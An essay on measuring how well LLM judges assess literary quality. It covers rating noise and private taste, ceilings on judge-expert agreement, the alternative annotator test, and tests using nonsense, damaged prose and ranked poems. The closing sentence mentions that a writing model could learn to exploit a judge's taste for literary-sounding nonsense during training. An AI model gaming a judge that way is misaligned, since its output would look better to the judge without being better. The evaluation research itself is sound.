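An editor who remembers giving a story 8 may give it 8 again for the sake of consistency. Noise then looks smaller than it is and private taste looks larger. Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023), in *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, measured the effect with pictures. They gave each of 75 images a short name, such as "Brooke" or "Fred", and had people rate the images twice. In a separate round, the participants saw only the names and rated the images from memory. The researchers treat a repeated rating as a blend of memory and fresh impression, each weighted by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. That allows them to subtract the contribution of memory:

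1 / fresh variance = 1 / repeat variance − 1 / memory variance

If repeated ratings had a variance of 0.5 and ratings from memory a variance of 2, a fresh impression would have a variance of 1 / (1/0.5 − 1/2), or about 0.67. The noise would be a third larger than the variance of the repeated ratings. In the experiments, memory mattered a lot when people rated a single image, but with nine or more images it changed the variance of repeated ratings by only about 10%.

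That is encouraging for researchers who use dozens of stories, but an editor who spent twenty minutes on a story may remember her score better than someone who glanced at a photograph. Researchers could borrow the method by giving editors the titles of some stories they won't reread and asking them to recall their scores. If the editors can do so, the interval between readings was too short.

Fatigue has the opposite effect, since tired readers rate erratically and their tastes will seem weaker than they are. *Mimological Reveries?*, a study of sound and emotion in poetry, divided 48 poems into eight groups and gave each participant only six, partly to limit fatigue. Editors who must read all 48 stories can do so in short batches over several weeks. If an editor rates every story lower by the same amount in the second round, researchers can subtract the drop. In Hönekopp's experiments, such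 shifts accounted for 2–3% of the variance.

The hardest problem is that an editor may change her mind for a good reason. In *What Is the Difference?*, an eye-tracking study of rereading, 50 people read Shakespeare's sonnets in more than one session. The number who could pick out a sonnet's main topic from six choices rose from 30 after the first session to 42 after the last, while the group's willingness to read the poem again fell from 3.78 to 3.18 on a five-point scale. They understood the poem better and may also have grown tired of it. A repeat-rating study would count both changes as noise if they differed from reader to reader, even though understanding a poem better is not an error.

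Researchers can look for such changes in two ways. If a story really improves on a second reading, many editors' scores for it should rise together. Shared shifts like this accounted for no more than about 0.1% of the variance in ratings of faces in each of Hönekopp's three experiments as a whole, but they could be much larger for a story with a concealed narrator. A third rating would reveal changes particular to one editor, because the third score should stay near the second after a real change of mind but is as likely to be near the first if the change was only noise.

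It may also help to have experts read each story twice before rating it. *Affinity for Poetry and Aesthetic Appreciation of Joyful and Sad Poems* used this instruction with 128 readers, citing earlier work in which rereading deepened appreciation. The scores would then reflect considered opinions, which suits a study of literary merit but not a study of how editors handle a pile of submissions.

Waiting years between ratings would cause a different problem, because tastes change. Hume's reader moved from Ovid to Horace to Tacitus because his taste changed, not because he was inconsistent. The stability of taste may also depend on the rater's age. Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017), in *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, found that people's rankings of paintings and photographs were most stable in early to middle adulthood.

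### What written reasons add

Two scores from the same editor can show that her rating changed but not why. If she writes "I hadn't noticed that the husband is still alive", researchers can treat the change as a correction. If she praises the same ending in both rounds but her score rises from 5 to 8, noise is more likely. Her written reasons can also show whether a stable preference follows a principle. An editor who marks down three stories for explaining their own symbols has a standard that others can understand and discuss.

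Her reasons may still have had little to do with her verdict. Gardiner (2004), in *Composition Evaluation as an Unfolding Process*, describes the common criticism that raters who score essays quickly and as a whole decide on a first impression, not a thorough reading. An editor who liked the opening paragraph and then has to fill in a comment box will look for something to praise, and a skilled writer can always find it. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that the editor was applying a standard.

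Researchers can better test an expert's stated reason by checking whether it predicts her new choices. Suppose an editor says she preferred the ornate story for its digressive narrator. Researchers can give her new pairs of stories, matched as closely as possible except that only one has a digressive narrator. If her choices follow her stated reason, it probably describes her taste. If they don't, but she makes the same choice every time she rereads the original pair, she has a stable preference that she has explained wrongly. Her preference would still correctly count as private taste in the scores, but a judge that learned from her explanation would learn the wrong preference.

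## Calculating the best score any judge could reach

The highest score any judge could reach depends only on how much the experts disagree, so researchers can calculate it from the experts' votes or ratings before running any judge. A judge whose scores level off well below that maximum is missing something the experts share.

### Choices between two texts

Suppose many experts choose the better text in each pair, and let *m* be the share who choose the majority's answer for a given pair. *m* ranges from 0.5 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. A judge has to give one answer per pair, so it does best by giving the majority's answer, which matches a randomly chosen expert with probability *m*. The highest score any judge could reach is therefore the average of *m* over all the pairs.

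With only a few votes per pair, researchers can't observe *m* directly. They can observe *A*, the share of pairs on which two experts agree. Two experts agree when both side with the majority or both side with the minority, so the chance that they agree on one pair is

a = m² + (1 − m)²

and *A* is the average of *a*. If a pair divides experts 80 to 20, two of them agree 68% of the time (0.64 + 0.04), while the best judge matches an expert 80% of the time.

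The attainable maximum can't be lower than *A*. Subtracting *a* from *m* gives

m − a = (2m − 1) × (1 − m)

Because *m* is between 0.5 and 1, neither factor is negative. So *m* is at least *a* on every pair, and its average is at least *A*. The two averages are equal only if every pair is either evenly split or unanimous, because those are the only cases where one of the factors is zero.

For the upper limit, solve the first equation for *m*:

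m = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

As *a* grows, *m* rises more slowly, so variation in *a* between pairs lowers the average *m*. For example, pairs with *a* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.9 have *m* = 0.50 and 0.95, which average 0.72. If both pairs had *a* = 0.7, the average agreement would be the same, but the average *m* would be 0.82. For a given average agreement A, the maximum score is therefore highest when *a* is the same for every pair, and it can't exceed (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

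| Share of pairs on which two experts agree | Lowest possible maximum | Highest possible maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

When two experts agree on 70% of pairs, the best score any judge could reach is 0.70 if experts are unanimous on 40% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, but 0.82 if they split about 82 to 18 on every pair.

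If the sample is large enough, a judge that matches individual experts on 65% of these pairs is proven to fall at least five points short of the best possible score. With 200 pairs and one expert's vote on each, the 95% interval around 0.65 runs from about 0.58 to 0.72, so a real study would need more votes. The calculation also doesn't show which pairs the judge gets wrong, so a complete audit needs other tests to identify them.

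A judge that scores 0.75 can't be classified, because it could be at the maximum or seven points below it. Unless the score was due to luck, it does show that the maximum is above 0.70.

More votes per pair can settle this, but a third vote adds no information. Three experts are unanimous on a pair with probability (3a − 1) / 2, which depends only on *a*, so they would agree on 55% of pairs at either end of the range. Ten votes separate the two ends well. If the pairs are a mixture of unanimous and evenly split ones, ten experts will all agree on about 40% of them. If every pair divides the experts 82 to 18, they will all agree on only 13%.

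These results assume that the experts are exchangeable, meaning that the researchers draw the expert whose vote the judge must match from the same pool as the others and don't identify that expert to the judge. A judge with information about that expert's taste can beat the calculated maximum. The results also assume that experts vote independently. If they talk before voting, they will agree more often, and the calculated maximum will be too high for experts who work alone.

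### Ratings

Ratings have a similar limit, expressed as a correlation. If two sets of ratings have nothing in common except shared quality, the correlation between them is the product of each one's correlation with shared quality. Two experts correlate at *r*, the single-rater reliability, so each must correlate with shared quality at √r. Likewise, the average rating of a panel with reliability *R* correlates with shared quality at √R.

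A perfect judge would have a correlation of 1 with shared quality. It would therefore correlate with one expert at 1 × √r and with a panel average at 1 × √R. No judge can exceed these values without knowing the experts' private tastes.

In Kaufman's study, the poets' ratings had a reliability of 0.33 for one rater and 0.83 for ten, so the limits on a judge's correlation with them are 0.57 and 0.91. A judge that correlates at 0.5 has reached 87% of its limit if the comparison is with single poets, but only 55% if it is with the average of all ten. A judge's reported correlation with "expert ratings" is therefore hard to interpret without the number of experts behind each rating.

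By the same rule, the correlation between one expert and the average of a panel that doesn't include her is √(r × R). *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) checked this against the scores that about 80 trained raters gave to 140 short speeches in English, nearly all by learners. Single-rater reliability for fluency was 0.371 and panel reliability was 0.979, so the formula predicts a correlation of 0.60 between one rater and the average. The measured correlation was 0.62. A judge scored against the average could reach at most 0.99, and Uehara's automatic scorer reached 0.82.

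Researchers must calculate the limit from the same texts they use to test the judge, because reliability falls in the top range and lowers the limit. In the invented example of top stories, two experts' ratings correlated at only 0.14, which puts the limit for matching one expert at 0.38. A judge that correlates at 0.35 with single experts on those stories is close to that limit, but it would look poor compared with the limit of 0.57 for the student poems.

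The split between taste and noise affects how far a judge could exceed this limit by learning one editor's taste, but not the limit itself. A judge tailored to a single editor could reach a correlation of 0.85 with her ratings in the invented panel whose disagreement was mostly taste, but only 0.65 in the one whose disagreement was mostly noise.

If ratings are bell-shaped, researchers can also use a correlation to calculate the best possible score on pairwise choices. The poets agreed on 61% of pairs, and from that figure alone, the best possible score could be anywhere from 61% to 73%. Assuming bell-shaped ratings narrows this to 69%.

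### Mistaking human agreement for the limit

A judge can agree with experts more than the experts agree with each other. For choices between two texts, the highest agreement a judge can reach is at least the agreement between experts. For ratings, the limit is √r, which is higher than the experts' own agreement, *r*, unless *r* is 0 or 1. Researchers have often assumed instead that people's agreement with each other limits a machine's agreement with them. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) took as its main hypothesis that agreement between annotators is an approximate upper bound on a classifier's performance.

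The assumption fails because both experts' private taste and noise reduce their agreement with each other. A judge with no private taste or noise of its own can agree with each expert better than the experts agree with each other, because only the expert's taste and noise reduce that agreement.

This mistake hides discernment failure. If experts agree on 70% of pairs and the judge stalls at 70%, a developer may conclude that nothing is left to learn, when the judge could be 12 points below the best possible score. Uehara's title has a milder form of the problem, since the "single-human ceiling" is the 0.62 that one rater achieves. Beating it is a real result, but the scorer is well below the true limit of 0.99, which the paper also calculates.

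### Comparing the judge with a panel and people with each other

Scoring a judge against an average of experts' scores can also make it look better than people. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports that pairs of human experts correlated at 0.158 on average, while its judge correlated at 0.715 with the mean of all 16 experts. The second correlation is more than four times the first, but the two aren't directly comparable because the mean of 16 experts' scores is much less noisy than one expert's scores.

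We can use the formulas above to estimate a fairer comparison. An expert with a single-rater reliability of 0.158 should correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other 15. The limit for a judge scored against all 16 is about 0.87. The judge still seems to follow the panel better than a typical expert does, but only about twice as well, and it hasn't reached the limit. These estimates are rough, partly because the judge and the experts both gave scores near the top of the scale, which left little variation to compare.

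*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) scored the same model answers on the same texts in two ways, against each of three human coders and against the coders' majority vote. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.08 higher on average against the majority vote. Combining the models' answers by majority vote and comparing the result with individual people raised alpha by 0.07. So the gain comes from combining votes, whether the voters are people or models.

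*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) handles this problem well. Two clinically trained annotators and two judges rated how far a chatbot's reply endorsed a distressed user's view of events. The annotators' agreement with each other (weighted kappa) was only 0.40, while the judges' agreement with the annotators' mean was 0.63 and 0.65. The researchers point out that averaging can produce such a gap, and warn against concluding that the judges outperformed the people. The human figure was also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64. On how soothing the replies were, the annotators agreed with each other at 0.80, and both judges' agreement with the annotators' mean was lower, even though the mean is an easier target.

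### Reading the limit off majority votes

A third mistake is to take the share of votes that went to the winner of each pair and treat the average as the highest attainable score. The true maximum is the average majority share among all the experts who could have voted. In a small sample, chance tends to inflate the winner's share, so the average tends to overestimate that maximum.

Suppose seven voters flip coins, so that no judge could match them more than half the time. Their votes will still split 7–0, 6–1, 5–2 or 4–3, and the majority will average 66% of the votes. With three voters it would average 75%, and with ten, 62%. A researcher who took the seven-vote average as the best score a judge could reach would wrongly blame a judge that scored 50% for falling 16 points short.

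*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had people choose the more persuasive of two arguments. Two people agreed 56.0% of the time, the majority averaged 65.2% of the votes, and the judge matched the majority's choice on 72.0% of pairs. The 65.2% describes how individuals voted and is inflated by sampling luck, while the 72.0% describes agreement with the winning side, so the two figures don't show that the judge beat a limit. The 56.0% implies that the highest rate at which any judge could expect to agree with one person is between 56% and 67%. The judge was probably not guessing, since its choices correlated at 0.49 with the share of people who preferred each argument.

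### Leaving one expert out

Researchers can avoid these mistakes by excluding each expert's own vote from the standard they use to score her. They set one expert aside, combine the others' votes or ratings, and measure how well the excluded expert and the judge each match the result. They repeat this for every expert, so that the judge and the experts are scored against equally reliable standards.

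*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) uses nearly this design in a study of images. Four people labelled 168 images, and each person's labels correlated with the mean of the other three at between 0.587 and 0.657. The judge correlated with the mean of all four at 0.698. A mean of four people is slightly less noisy than a mean of three, but by the formulas above the judge would have correlated with a mean of three at about 0.68, which is probably still higher than any of the four people. A more serious concern is that the researchers picked the images to cover the judge's scores evenly, which spreads out those scores and may raise the judge's correlations more than those between people.

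The same procedure gives a conservative estimate of the highest score any judge could reach on pairwise choices. Researchers use the majority vote of the other experts to predict the vote of the one left out. No method can beat the maximum on average, so the majority's success rate is a lower limit that sampling luck doesn't inflate. If experts chose by coin flip, the rate would be 50%, which is the true maximum. If two experts agree on 70% of pairs and every pair divides experts 82 to 18, the majority of nine experts would predict the tenth about 81% of the time. With the same 70% agreement, but some pairs unanimous and the rest evenly split, the rate would be 70%. With ten experts, this test could show whether a judge at 0.75 has room to improve.

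*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) uses a related method for emotion labels. It divides each text's annotators into two groups, calculates the limit from one group's labels, and scores the model against the other's. If the model appears to beat the limit by more than chance allows, the paper treats this as a sign of a problem rather than superhuman performance. The limit may be too low, the test labels may have leaked into the model's training data, or the two calculations may not match.

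### The alternative annotator test

Comparing a judge with an absent expert still leaves open how large a difference is convincing. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison into a statistical test of whether a judge can replace a human annotator. They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 texts. The test has four steps:

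1. Set one expert aside. For each text, measure how closely the judge's answer and the absent expert's answer match those of the remaining experts.
2. Count how often the judge is at least as close as the absent expert, and how often the expert is at least as close as the judge.
3. Test whether the judge's rate is higher than the expert's rate minus an allowance, ε, for the judge's lower cost. Repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests.
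4. Calculate the share of experts the judge has beaten in this way. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance (ε) of 0.2 for experts, because experts are expensive. Given enough texts, a judge could then pass even if it were at least as close on only 70% of them and the expert on 85%. A pass at 0.2 shows that the judge is not much worse than one more expert. To show that it is better, researchers have to set ε to zero. *LEXam* (2025) did this with 50 law-exam answers and three experts, and its judge, which combined several models, beat all three.

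Failing the test is weaker evidence than passing it. When experts compared chatbot conversations, GPT-4o matched the majority's choice 68% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 66% of the time. GPT-4o still failed with an allowance of 0.2. But only about two experts had judged each item, so there may have been too little data for any judge to pass. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that high disagreement among annotators makes a pass less likely, because it is hard to tell whether the model or a human annotator is closer to an inconsistent group.

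They also propose a score for comparing judges, the average advantage probability. Each expert is left out in turn, and the score is the average share of texts on which the judge is at least as close to the remaining experts as the one left out. Ties count in the judge's favour, so even a judge that guesses can score high. If the judge and seven experts all flipped coins to choose between two texts, the score would be about 83%, and with three experts it would be 87.5%. *STATe-of-Thoughts* reports 84.1% for its judge of persuasive arguments, which is not impressive by itself. Ties inflate the result of the replacement test less, because they count for the expert too.

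Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge gets a perfect advantage score if it always gives the experts' majority choice or mean rating. Their proof resembles the derivation of the attainable maximum, but its majority includes the absent expert's own vote. When experts are divided, a judge that sees only the texts can't know which way a particular sample of them voted. A perfect score is therefore not a realistic target, and a lower score doesn't prove discernment failure.

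*AltRA-Test* extends the method to studies in which different people rate different texts. It repeatedly draws several human votes per text, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether agreement within the group falls by more than a set margin. On a dataset about persuasion, human agreement (alpha) was 0.31. With the default prompt, swapping in any of 11 judges lowered it to 0.18 or less, and no judge passed with any prompt the researchers tried. The people shared a standard that the judges didn't follow, so human disagreement can't be the whole explanation. But the test can't detect errors that the judge shares with the people, and if people's tastes divide them into two groups, a judge can pass by following the larger group and ignoring the smaller one.

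A judge can pass clearly and still be well below the attainable maximum, because a single expert usually is too. One of Kaufman's poets should correlate with the average of the other nine at about 0.52, while the limit for a judge is 0.90. A judge that also scored 0.52 would be a reasonable replacement for a tenth poet but would still miss much of what the poets agree on.

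## Testing the judge on texts whose order is not in dispute

The attainable maximum shows how far a judge falls short, but not what it is missing. Researchers can find out what by testing it on pairs of texts that all competent readers put in the same order. Differences of taste can't explain a wrong answer on such a pair, so repeated wrong answers are evidence of discernment failure.

Researchers can build pairs of texts whose order is not in dispute in three practical ways. They can pair a sensible text with a nonsensical one, pair a good text with a damaged copy of it, or take texts from groups that clearly differ in quality. In each case, they need human readers to confirm the order, because what is obvious to the person who built the pair may not be obvious to others.

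### Sense against nonsense

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested whether OpenAI's GPT models could distinguish good prose from words that only sound literary. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, he began with three short, simple sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and notices a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched variations, using words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate their literary quality out of 10. One of the most extreme variations was "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum".

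Heilig repeated the tests many times on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They consistently rated the nonsense higher than the simple text, even with reasoning switched on. Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower its rating. His research had not been peer reviewed when the news agency AFP described it in March 2026. AFP's account gives no scores, so it doesn't show how much higher the models rated the nonsense.

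That matters because the simple text is hardly good writing. A reader who gave it a 2 and the nonsense a 3 for its sound would not be making a serious mistake. Giving the nonsense an 8, or preferring it to an accomplished paragraph, would be much worse.

A stronger test would start with two accomplished passages, one plain and one ornate. For each, the researchers would make a second version by moving nouns and verbs between sentences until the passage means nothing. Grammar, length and vocabulary would stay the same, so the judge couldn't find the better version by counting rare words. The scores in this table are invented.

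| | Original | Scrambled | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain passage | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Ornate passage | 8 | 7 | 1 |

This judge marks nonsense down in plain prose but barely does so in ornate prose. If it only preferred ornate prose, it would give both ornate versions a few extra points, and nonsense would still lower the score by about four points in each row. Hume would call that preference a blameless matter of taste.

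Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved in Heilig's research, told AFP that the effect could short-circuit a model's judgement, but that he wasn't sure humans are very different.

Some evidence supports him. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), an experiment on Czech poetry, readers gave modern poems by human authors an average of 1.61 for making sense and human-written nonsense poems 1.71, a difference that was not significant. Readers did rate the nonsense poems as less serious, and nonsense verse is a playful genre with its own craft, unlike a string of jargon. Still, if modern poems make no more sense to readers than nonsense does, a judge's failure to separate the two is weak evidence against the judge. The test works better with prose, where readers expect sentences to mean something.

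Readers also find more meaning when they expect it. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) describes experiments in which people rated the same metaphors as more meaningful when they believed a famous twentieth-century poet, rather than a computer program, had written them. The human readers in a nonsense test should therefore not see authors' names.

The editors may also need more time than they normally take. In 2001 the critic B. R. Myers argued in The Atlantic that much prestigious fiction works only on people who read quickly, "with just enough attention to register the bold use of words". *The Easy Promise of Hidden Revelations*, a newsletter essay, applies his argument to language models' prose. Many critics admire the novelists Myers attacked, so his verdict on them is disputed, but his claim about speed is easy to test. One group of editors could rate the passages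 as fast as they read submissions, and another could paraphrase every sentence before rating them.

A nonsense passage belongs in the test only if the careful editors recognise it as nonsense, even if the hurried editors are fooled. A judge that rates such a passage highly has failed. The test should also exclude images that careful readers dispute. For example, the New Statesman's critic thought that nothing a person could perceive matched "the kind of walking that made benches become men", but the phrase comes from a story by Jamir Nazir that the Commonwealth prize judges honoured.

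Nonsense tests also become less reliable over time. After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed GPT calling some of his phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspected that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognize them. The model could also have been trained on published accounts of the test. Either way, a judge can learn to recognize earlier test passages without getting better at judging writing, so researchers should write new passages for each round of tests and keep them private.

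A judge that passes can tell meaning from sound. That is a low bar, since every text in the top range makes sense.

### Damage to good prose

Damaging a good text lets researchers choose which of the judge's abilities they test. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) used passages from five novels: Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Gabriel García Márquez's *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*, F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby* and George Orwell's *1984*. Moëll wrote six damaged versions of each by hand. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 then scored the originals and the damaged versions out of 10, in five runs.

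| Damage | Method | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Common synonyms replace unusual words | 0.41 |
| Imagery | Metaphors and sensory details removed | 0.56 |
| Rhythm | Sentences made short and uniform | 1.99 |
| Voice | Passage rewritten in neutral prose | 2.34 |
| Structure | Complex sentences broken into fragments | 2.78 |
| Combined | All of the above | 5.64 |

The model often praised "precise vocabulary" in its reasoning, yet simplifying a passage's vocabulary lowered its score by less than half a point. A judge's stated reasons can have little to do with its scores. Developers can learn more about what raises those scores by changing the text and comparing the results than by reading the judge's reasons.

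It is less clear that the judge was wrong about vocabulary. In the opening of *Beloved*, Moëll changed "spiteful" to "mean" and "venom" to "anger". Editors might take off three points for that, or they might hardly mind. Moëll had no human ratings and lists this as a limitation. The edits also differed in size. The neutral version of the same opening begins "The house at 124 was haunted", which replaces nearly all of Morrison's wording and states what she only implies. A larger loss for voice than for vocabulary may just reflect a larger edit.

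The averages hide large differences between authors. Neutral prose lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points and Orwell's by 0.4, while uniform sentences lowered Fitzgerald's by 5.4 and Morrison's by 0.2. With this much variation, five passages are too few to show which qualities generally affect the judge's scores. The paper's significance tests also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they treat the 25 scores for each type of damage as independent, when they come from five passages scored five times each. For the combined damage, the paper reports a probability of about 6 in 100 million of seeing such losses by chance. If each passage counted once, the same test could not give a probability below 1 in 16, even though all five passages lost points.

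A ten-point scale also limits how far scores can fall. The five kinds of damage, applied separately, lowered scores by a total of 8.1 points, but the version combining them lost only 5.6. Moëll attributes this to the bottom of the scale, since a passage that has already dropped to 4 can't fall much further. Asking the judge to choose between versions avoids the problem.

The more serious problem is that the judge recognized some of the books. In a related part of the study, DeepSeek R1 rated 30 texts, ranging from literary classics to anonymous forum posts. In its reasoning, it named the author or the work for six of them, including four of the five literary openings. Those four averaged 9.5, while the fifth, from James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, scored 8. A judge may also recognize a text without naming it or its author.

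Moëll argues that the judge can't simply have been rewarding famous texts, because the damaged versions would then have kept their high scores. But a judge that has memorized *Mrs Dalloway* could give a passage a lower score for departing from the original. The opening of *Beloved* is still easy to recognize after a few words are replaced with synonyms, but much harder after it is rewritten in neutral prose. Memorization alone could therefore produce a small drop in score when the vocabulary is damaged and a large one when the voice is.

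Moëll also wrote imitations of the five literary authors on new subjects. The imitations averaged 7.8 and the originals 9.3. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory either, because the imitations are worse, as Moëll admits.

Researchers can address both problems by using accomplished texts that no model has seen, such as unpublished stories by professional writers, and by adding harmless edits. For a harmless edit, a good writer changes as much of the passage as the damaging edit did but keeps it equally good. A judge that reacts to the damage will lower its score only for the damaged version, while one that reacts to any change, or prefers the original wording for some other reason, will lower its score for both edited versions.

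### Damage to plots and poems

Moëll's edits affect sentences, so a judge could detect all of them without following the story. Testing whether a judge follows the story requires edits that damage the text but leave every sentence intact.

The simplest flaw to test is a contradicted detail. Suppose the widow in the spare story sells her husband's bench vice in the first scene and uses it to clamp a chair leg in the last. The researchers can put the two sentences next to each other in one version and three thousand words apart in another. If the judge catches the contradiction only when they are next to each other, it can recognize an inconsistency but doesn't keep track of the whole story.

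Researchers can break a plot's logic by removing the fact that makes the ending possible. If a widow gets into a locked workshop because a neighbour mentioned a spare key, for example, they can replace the neighbour's remark with one of equal length about the weather. If they only deleted the remark, the judge might prefer the original just because it is longer.

Shuffling scenes needs more care. If the researchers only swap two scenes, a "she" with nobody to refer to will reveal the swap. They have to repair such links so that the only fault is the order. For example, a widow might grieve over a letter she hasn't yet found. They also have to make sure that nobody can read the misplaced scene as a flashback. Some stories lose nothing when their scenes are reordered, and readers will occasionally take a contradiction as a sign that the narrator is lying.

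In poetry, metre is the easiest thing to damage precisely. Thomas Gray's line "The curfew tolls the knell of parting day" alternates unstressed and stressed syllables. "The curfew tolls the knell of the day that parts" has almost the same words and the same meaning, but the extra unstressed syllable after "knell of" breaks the rhythm. Gray's line is too famous for a real test, but a poet could damage new verse in the same way. A harmless edit, for comparison, would change as many words but keep the metre.

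Reordering lines works best in a poem that develops an argument or tells a story. A poem that lists things seen from a train may be just as good in another order, and then neither version is the right answer. Each line the researchers move should be a complete sentence, or the move will also break the grammar. In a rhymed poem, they can swap only lines that rhyme with each other.

Human readers can settle these doubtful cases. Ten editors could see the two versions of each text in random order, without knowing which is the original, and the researchers would keep the pairs in which at least nine editors prefer the original. If the editors chose at random, a pair would pass only about once in 93 times. A second group of editors should then take the finished test, because the researchers will have kept only the pairs on which the first group did well, so that group's score would be too high.

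Suppose the new editors choose the original in 95 of 100 pairs and the judge chooses it in 70. The 95% interval for the judge runs from about 61% to 79%, so the judge is missing something that the editors can see. If the editors had also scored 70, the judge's 70 would be no evidence against it.

Choosing between two versions of one story is easier than the judge's normal work, because the judge can find the one sentence that differs and consider only that. When it compares two different stories, it has to find the contradiction without that help. The researchers should therefore also have the judge score each version separately, or compare the damaged story with a different one that editors consider as good as the undamaged original. A judge that succeeds only when it sees both versions together can recognize a fault once the comparison has located it, but will often miss the same fault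 in its normal work.

### Groups of known quality

Damaged texts are artificial, so some researchers prefer texts that editors or contests have already sorted. In *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025) used 90 poems that Lamb, Brown and Clarke had collected in 2015. Thirty came from *Poetry*, one of the field's most prestigious magazines, and thirty from magazines that paid $5 to $10 per poem. Lamb and colleagues took the last thirty from a web forum for beginners, choosing poems that had received no positive comments.

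Sawicki and colleagues drew 100 batches of 15 poems, with five from each group, and had Claude 3 Opus rank each batch for quality. They then ordered all 90 poems by average rank, and this order had a correlation of 0.87 with the three groups. If we number the groups 1, 2 and 3, the correlation equals 1 minus three quarters of the average squared difference between a poem's group and the third of the list it landed in. A correlation of 0.87 therefore means that 16 of the 90 poems landed in the wrong third, or fewer if some were off by two.

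Sawicki and colleagues compare this with 0.38, the best result from lay readers who rated the same poems for Lamb and colleagues. But the 0.38 came from ratings of novelty. When the lay readers rated quality, the correlation was −0.33, so they tended to prefer the beginners' poems. The model did far better, but readers with that preference are easy to beat. *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) discusses another experiment in which lay readers liked ChatGPT's poems better than those of famous poets. A fair human control would be poets and editors who hadn't seen the poems before.

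The three groups' scores are also unevenly spaced. In each batch, the top poem got 15 points and the last got 1. The *Poetry* poems averaged 11.65 points, those from small magazines 9.06 and the beginners' 3.33. These averages allow a rough estimate of how often the model preferred a *Poetry* poem to one from a small magazine.

A poem gets one point plus one for each poem it beats. On average, a *Poetry* poem beats two of the four others in its group, which gives it 3 points. The remaining 8.65 are wins against the ten poems from the other groups. If it beat all five beginners' poems, it won 3.65 of its five comparisons with small-magazine poems, or 73%. The beginners' average of 3.33 points means that each of their poems averaged only a third of a win against the magazine poems. Even if all those wins came against *Poetry*, the 73% would rise only to 80%. The same average implies that the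 model placed the poems of either magazine group above the beginners' at least 93% of the time.

So most of the 0.87 comes from recognizing beginners' poems. When both poems were published, the model disagreed with the magazines' ranking in at least one comparison out of five. We can't tell how many of these were errors, because where a poem appears depends on its quality, where the poet sent it, and what the editors needed that month, and a small magazine sometimes prints the better poem. If experienced editors also agreed with the magazines' ranking about 75% of the time, the model would be doing as well as they do.

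Here too, the model may have recognized the poems. It had to list each poem's author and title with its score, so it probably saw the names, and the *Poetry* poems may have been in its training data. But names can't explain the whole result. When Claude 3 Opus ranked all 90 poems in one prompt, with the same output format, the correlation for quality was only 0.57, even after the researchers averaged ten rankings. It was also 0.57 when the model sorted the poems one at a time without comparing them. Small batches evidently helped, but so did averaging, since each poem appeared in about 17 batches.

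The researchers also had the model rank the poems by how *unlike* other poems they were and, separately, by how *similar* they were. The two orders should have been roughly opposite, but the *Poetry* poems came first both times, with averages of 10.83 and 11.22, and the beginners' poems came last. The model seems to have ranked the poems by the same overall assessment both times. That assessment follows the prestige of the venue quite well, but the test doesn't show whether it comes from the imagery, the polish or the poet's name.

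### One judge could produce all these results

A single judge could sort poems this well and also rate "eschaton pooling in existential void" highly if it rewarded writing for sounding literary. Among poems that people actually submit, the ones that sound literary probably tend to be better, so such a judge would put *Poetry* well above the beginners' forum. It would also rate Heilig's sentences highly, because they sound literary even though they have no other merit. The studies used different models, which may explain part of the apparent conflict between their results.

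Moëll's results only partly fit this explanation. DeepSeek R1's scores were sensitive to voice and sentence structure, as they would be if it judged surface features, but vocabulary hardly affected them, whereas Heilig's models apparently gave higher scores to texts with strange words. Perhaps adding strange words affects scores more than removing apt ones does. Or DeepSeek R1 may have kept its scores high because it still recognized the books.

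Running all the tests on one judge would help to settle this. Researchers could also add a fourth group to Sawicki's batches by scrambling the nouns and verbs in new poems that editors admire. If editors rank the scrambled poems last and the judge ranks them close to the originals, the judge's good results on the other three groups came largely from surface features of the poems.

### Why an easy pass says little about the top range

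Suppose two judges compare stories whose quality differs by 4 points on some scale. The random errors in their comparisons follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 2 points for the weaker judge and 1 point for the stronger one. The weaker judge then picks the better story 98% of the time, and the stronger judge almost always does. A test with 50 such pairs would probably not distinguish the judges. On excellent stories that differ by half a point, the weaker judge is right 60% of the time and the stronger one 69%.

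The calculation also makes both judges look better than they are, because it assumes that they use the same evidence for large and small differences. A judge can reject a beginner's poem for its clichés and a broken story for its contradictions. Two excellent stories have neither, so the evidence that let the judge pass the easy test may not help it choose between them. An easy test is informative mainly when the judge fails it. Even then, the failure may not explain the judge's mistakes on excellent texts. A tendency to favor nonsense can't explain mistakes about stories that make sense, although a writing model could still learn to exploit it during training.

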